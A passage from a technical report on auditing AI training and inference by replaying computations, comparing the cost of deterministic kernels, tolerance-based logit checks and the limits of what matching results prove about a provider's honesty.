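In a complete test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted a false loss report, a false update size and a skipped update in a 100-step run. Two of the three were among the ten steps drawn at random for checking. The auditor rejected the run at step 35, where the provider had reported an update size of 0 and the replay gave 0.085. By then the auditor had checked eight of the ten selected steps and replayed 34 steps, because checking a step requires replaying the steps leading up to it and sometimes an earlier stretch. The audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

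### The total cost

Let the cost of serving all requests with ordinary kernels be 1. If deterministic kernels reduce throughput by a fraction $L$, the same service costs $1/(1-L)$. Suppose the auditor re-runs a share $p$ of the requests, and each re-run costs $r$ times as much as serving the request with deterministic kernels. The total is then

$$\frac{1+pr}{1-L}.$$

If deterministic kernels reduce throughput by 34%, which is within the range Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang's deterministic mode, auditing 1% of requests at $r = 1$ brings the total to 1.01/0.66 = 1.53 times the baseline. Slower normal service accounts for 0.515 of the extra 0.53, and the audits account for 0.015. The table uses $r = 1$ throughout.

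| Throughput loss | Where this loss occurred | 1% audited | 10% audited | All audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | EigenAI, complete model run | 1.03 | 1.12 | 2.04 |
| 5% | Detent, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.06 | 1.16 | 2.11 |
| 17% | SGLang's deterministic mode on chats, late 2026 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 2.41 |
| 34% | Within the range for the same mode, early 2026 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 3.03 |
| 74% | vLLM's batch-invariant mode, worst case | 3.88 | 4.23 | 7.69 |

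The extra cost is $(L + pr)/(1-L)$, so audits cost more than the slowdown only if $pr$ exceeds $L$. When audits are rare, faster kernels therefore save more than cheaper replays. At a 34% loss and 1% audited, making each replay ten times cheaper would lower the total cost only from 1.530 to 1.517, while halving the loss to 17% would lower it to 1.22.

In short training runs, replay can take more compute than is lost to lower throughput. In *ReplayAudit*'s complete test, each selected step led to about 4.25 steps of replay. If the auditor had finished all ten selected steps at that rate, $pr$ would have been 0.43, several times the 12% throughput loss. The audited share can be much smaller in longer runs. If 1% of steps are false, 299 random picks give a 95% chance of selecting at least one false step, whether the run has 10,000 steps or a million.

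The provider bears the cost of slower kernels on every request, audited or not, and presumably passes it on to all customers. The auditor or client usually pays for the replays, though EigenAI may fund routine checks from usage fees, and it rewards successful challengers from the operator's deposit. If a provider wants deterministic kernels anyway, as DeepSeek did for its own training, auditing adds only the cost of the replays.

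#### Determinism for selected requests

A provider can reduce the slowdown by making only some requests deterministic, as LLM-42 allows. In a test by Gond and colleagues, one of eleven requests was deterministic. With that mix, if an auditor re-ran a tenth of the deterministic requests at $r = 1$, the total would be about 1.03 with LLM-42 and 2.26 with SGLang's deterministic mode. LLM-42's advantage is smaller on chats, where even a few deterministic requests slow it noticeably.

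LLM-42 guarantees repeatable answers only for requests that the user marks in advance. The provider sees the mark when a request arrives, so it could run marked requests honestly and send the rest to a cheaper model, even if the user chooses which requests to mark at random. Selective determinism suits a customer who may need to reproduce a few answers in a dispute, but an inspector who wants to know how the provider treats all requests needs every answer to be repeatable, or a different kind of test.

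### Accepting small differences instead

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeating a language model's computation exactly is infeasible because numerical differences are unavoidable. The matching runs in EigenAI and *ReplayAudit* contradict this as a general claim. The argument is more persuasive as a practical objection, because many providers won't accept slower kernels or keep identical GPUs available for auditors.

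In one auditing method, the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model and commits to the logits from each ordinary run. The auditor sends normal-looking requests and waits until the answers arrive to reveal which requests were tests. For those requests, the provider must recompute the logits in 32-bit arithmetic inside a trusted execution environment and prove how far the original logits were from the recomputed ones. The auditor never sees the weights, which they would need to replay a request directly.

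Guo and colleagues measure the distance between two sets of token probabilities. A distance of 0.1 means 10% of the probability has moved to other tokens. For a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest bfloat16 runs, 1.7% when the provider secretly used an 8-bit format, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds a chosen threshold at too many steps.

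Recording the logits reduces throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as normal processing, but the provider needs so few proofs that they add little to the total. If one request in 100,000 is a test and processor time costs as much as GPU time, the formula gives a total of 1.007 to 1.018.

#### What fits inside the tolerance

A tolerance catches some changes much more reliably than others. With thresholds that should flag at most one honest answer in 100,000, Guo and colleagues caught 42% to 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers computed in the 8-bit format.

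The auditor can make up for this with more tests if the provider cheats often. If the provider alters a fraction $\alpha$ of answers and each test catches an altered answer with probability $d$, a 95% chance of at least one detection requires

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha d)}$$

tests. Exact matching has $d = 1$ if the provider's change affects the bits that the auditor compares. The table compares this with $d = 1\%$, the value in Guo and colleagues' own example.

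| Share of answers altered | Tests with exact matching | Tests with 1% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 300,000 |

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating provider alters at least 10% of answers, since smaller savings wouldn't be worth the trouble. For a service with billions of requests a day, 3,000 tests would add little work. In the last row, however, the auditor would expect three true detections and up to three false alarms, so it couldn't tell a cheating provider from an honest one. A provider with a political or military motive might need to alter only a few answers.

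Small changes can add up during training. *ReplayAudit* rejects tolerances because a provider could stay within the limit at every step while gradually steering the model toward a different result.

The tolerance must also cover every kind of machine and software that an honest provider might have used. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows this for files of compressed weights, which differ slightly between software environments. To accept unaltered files from five known pairs of environments, an auditor could flag a file only if more than 0.19% of its weights differed noticeably. In a model with 1.1 billion compressed weights, a provider could then alter about two million of them without being flagged. An auditor who knows the exact environment can set a tighter limit.

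Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold by running the agreed configuration on trusted hardware, so their verifier still needs the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. Allowing a tolerance mainly removes the need to match kernels, batch sizes and GPUs. This works well for a customer who suspects a cheaper model was used, but poorly for an inspector looking for rare or deliberately hidden changes.

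### What matching bits do not prove

A match shows that the recorded program, weights and inputs produce the recorded result, but not that the result is right or the model safe. If the client and provider agreed on a dataset containing harmful examples, an honest replay reproduces the harm, and *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes this case. A faulty kernel can also repeat its error exactly, as DASH's masking bug would have done.

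A match also does not show that the provider did the work at the stated time or on the stated machine. Someone else could have computed the same bits, or the provider could have copied them from an earlier identical request. In training, replaying a few intervals does not prove that the others are correct. A later step can pass even if an earlier one was false, because the provider may have computed the later step correctly from a state that was already wrong.

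An auditor can't replay some parts of a computation. If a model looks up a share price or searches the web, the same query may return a different result later. The auditor can check what the model did with the recorded reply, but needs other evidence that the reply was genuine. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of such calls to EigenAI's receipts.

The auditor can replay only what the provider recorded. A provider could leave some requests out of the log or train a second model on other machines, and every recorded computation would still match. To find unrecorded work, the auditor needs a count of the provider's chips and some measurement of their activity, such as power use or network traffic.
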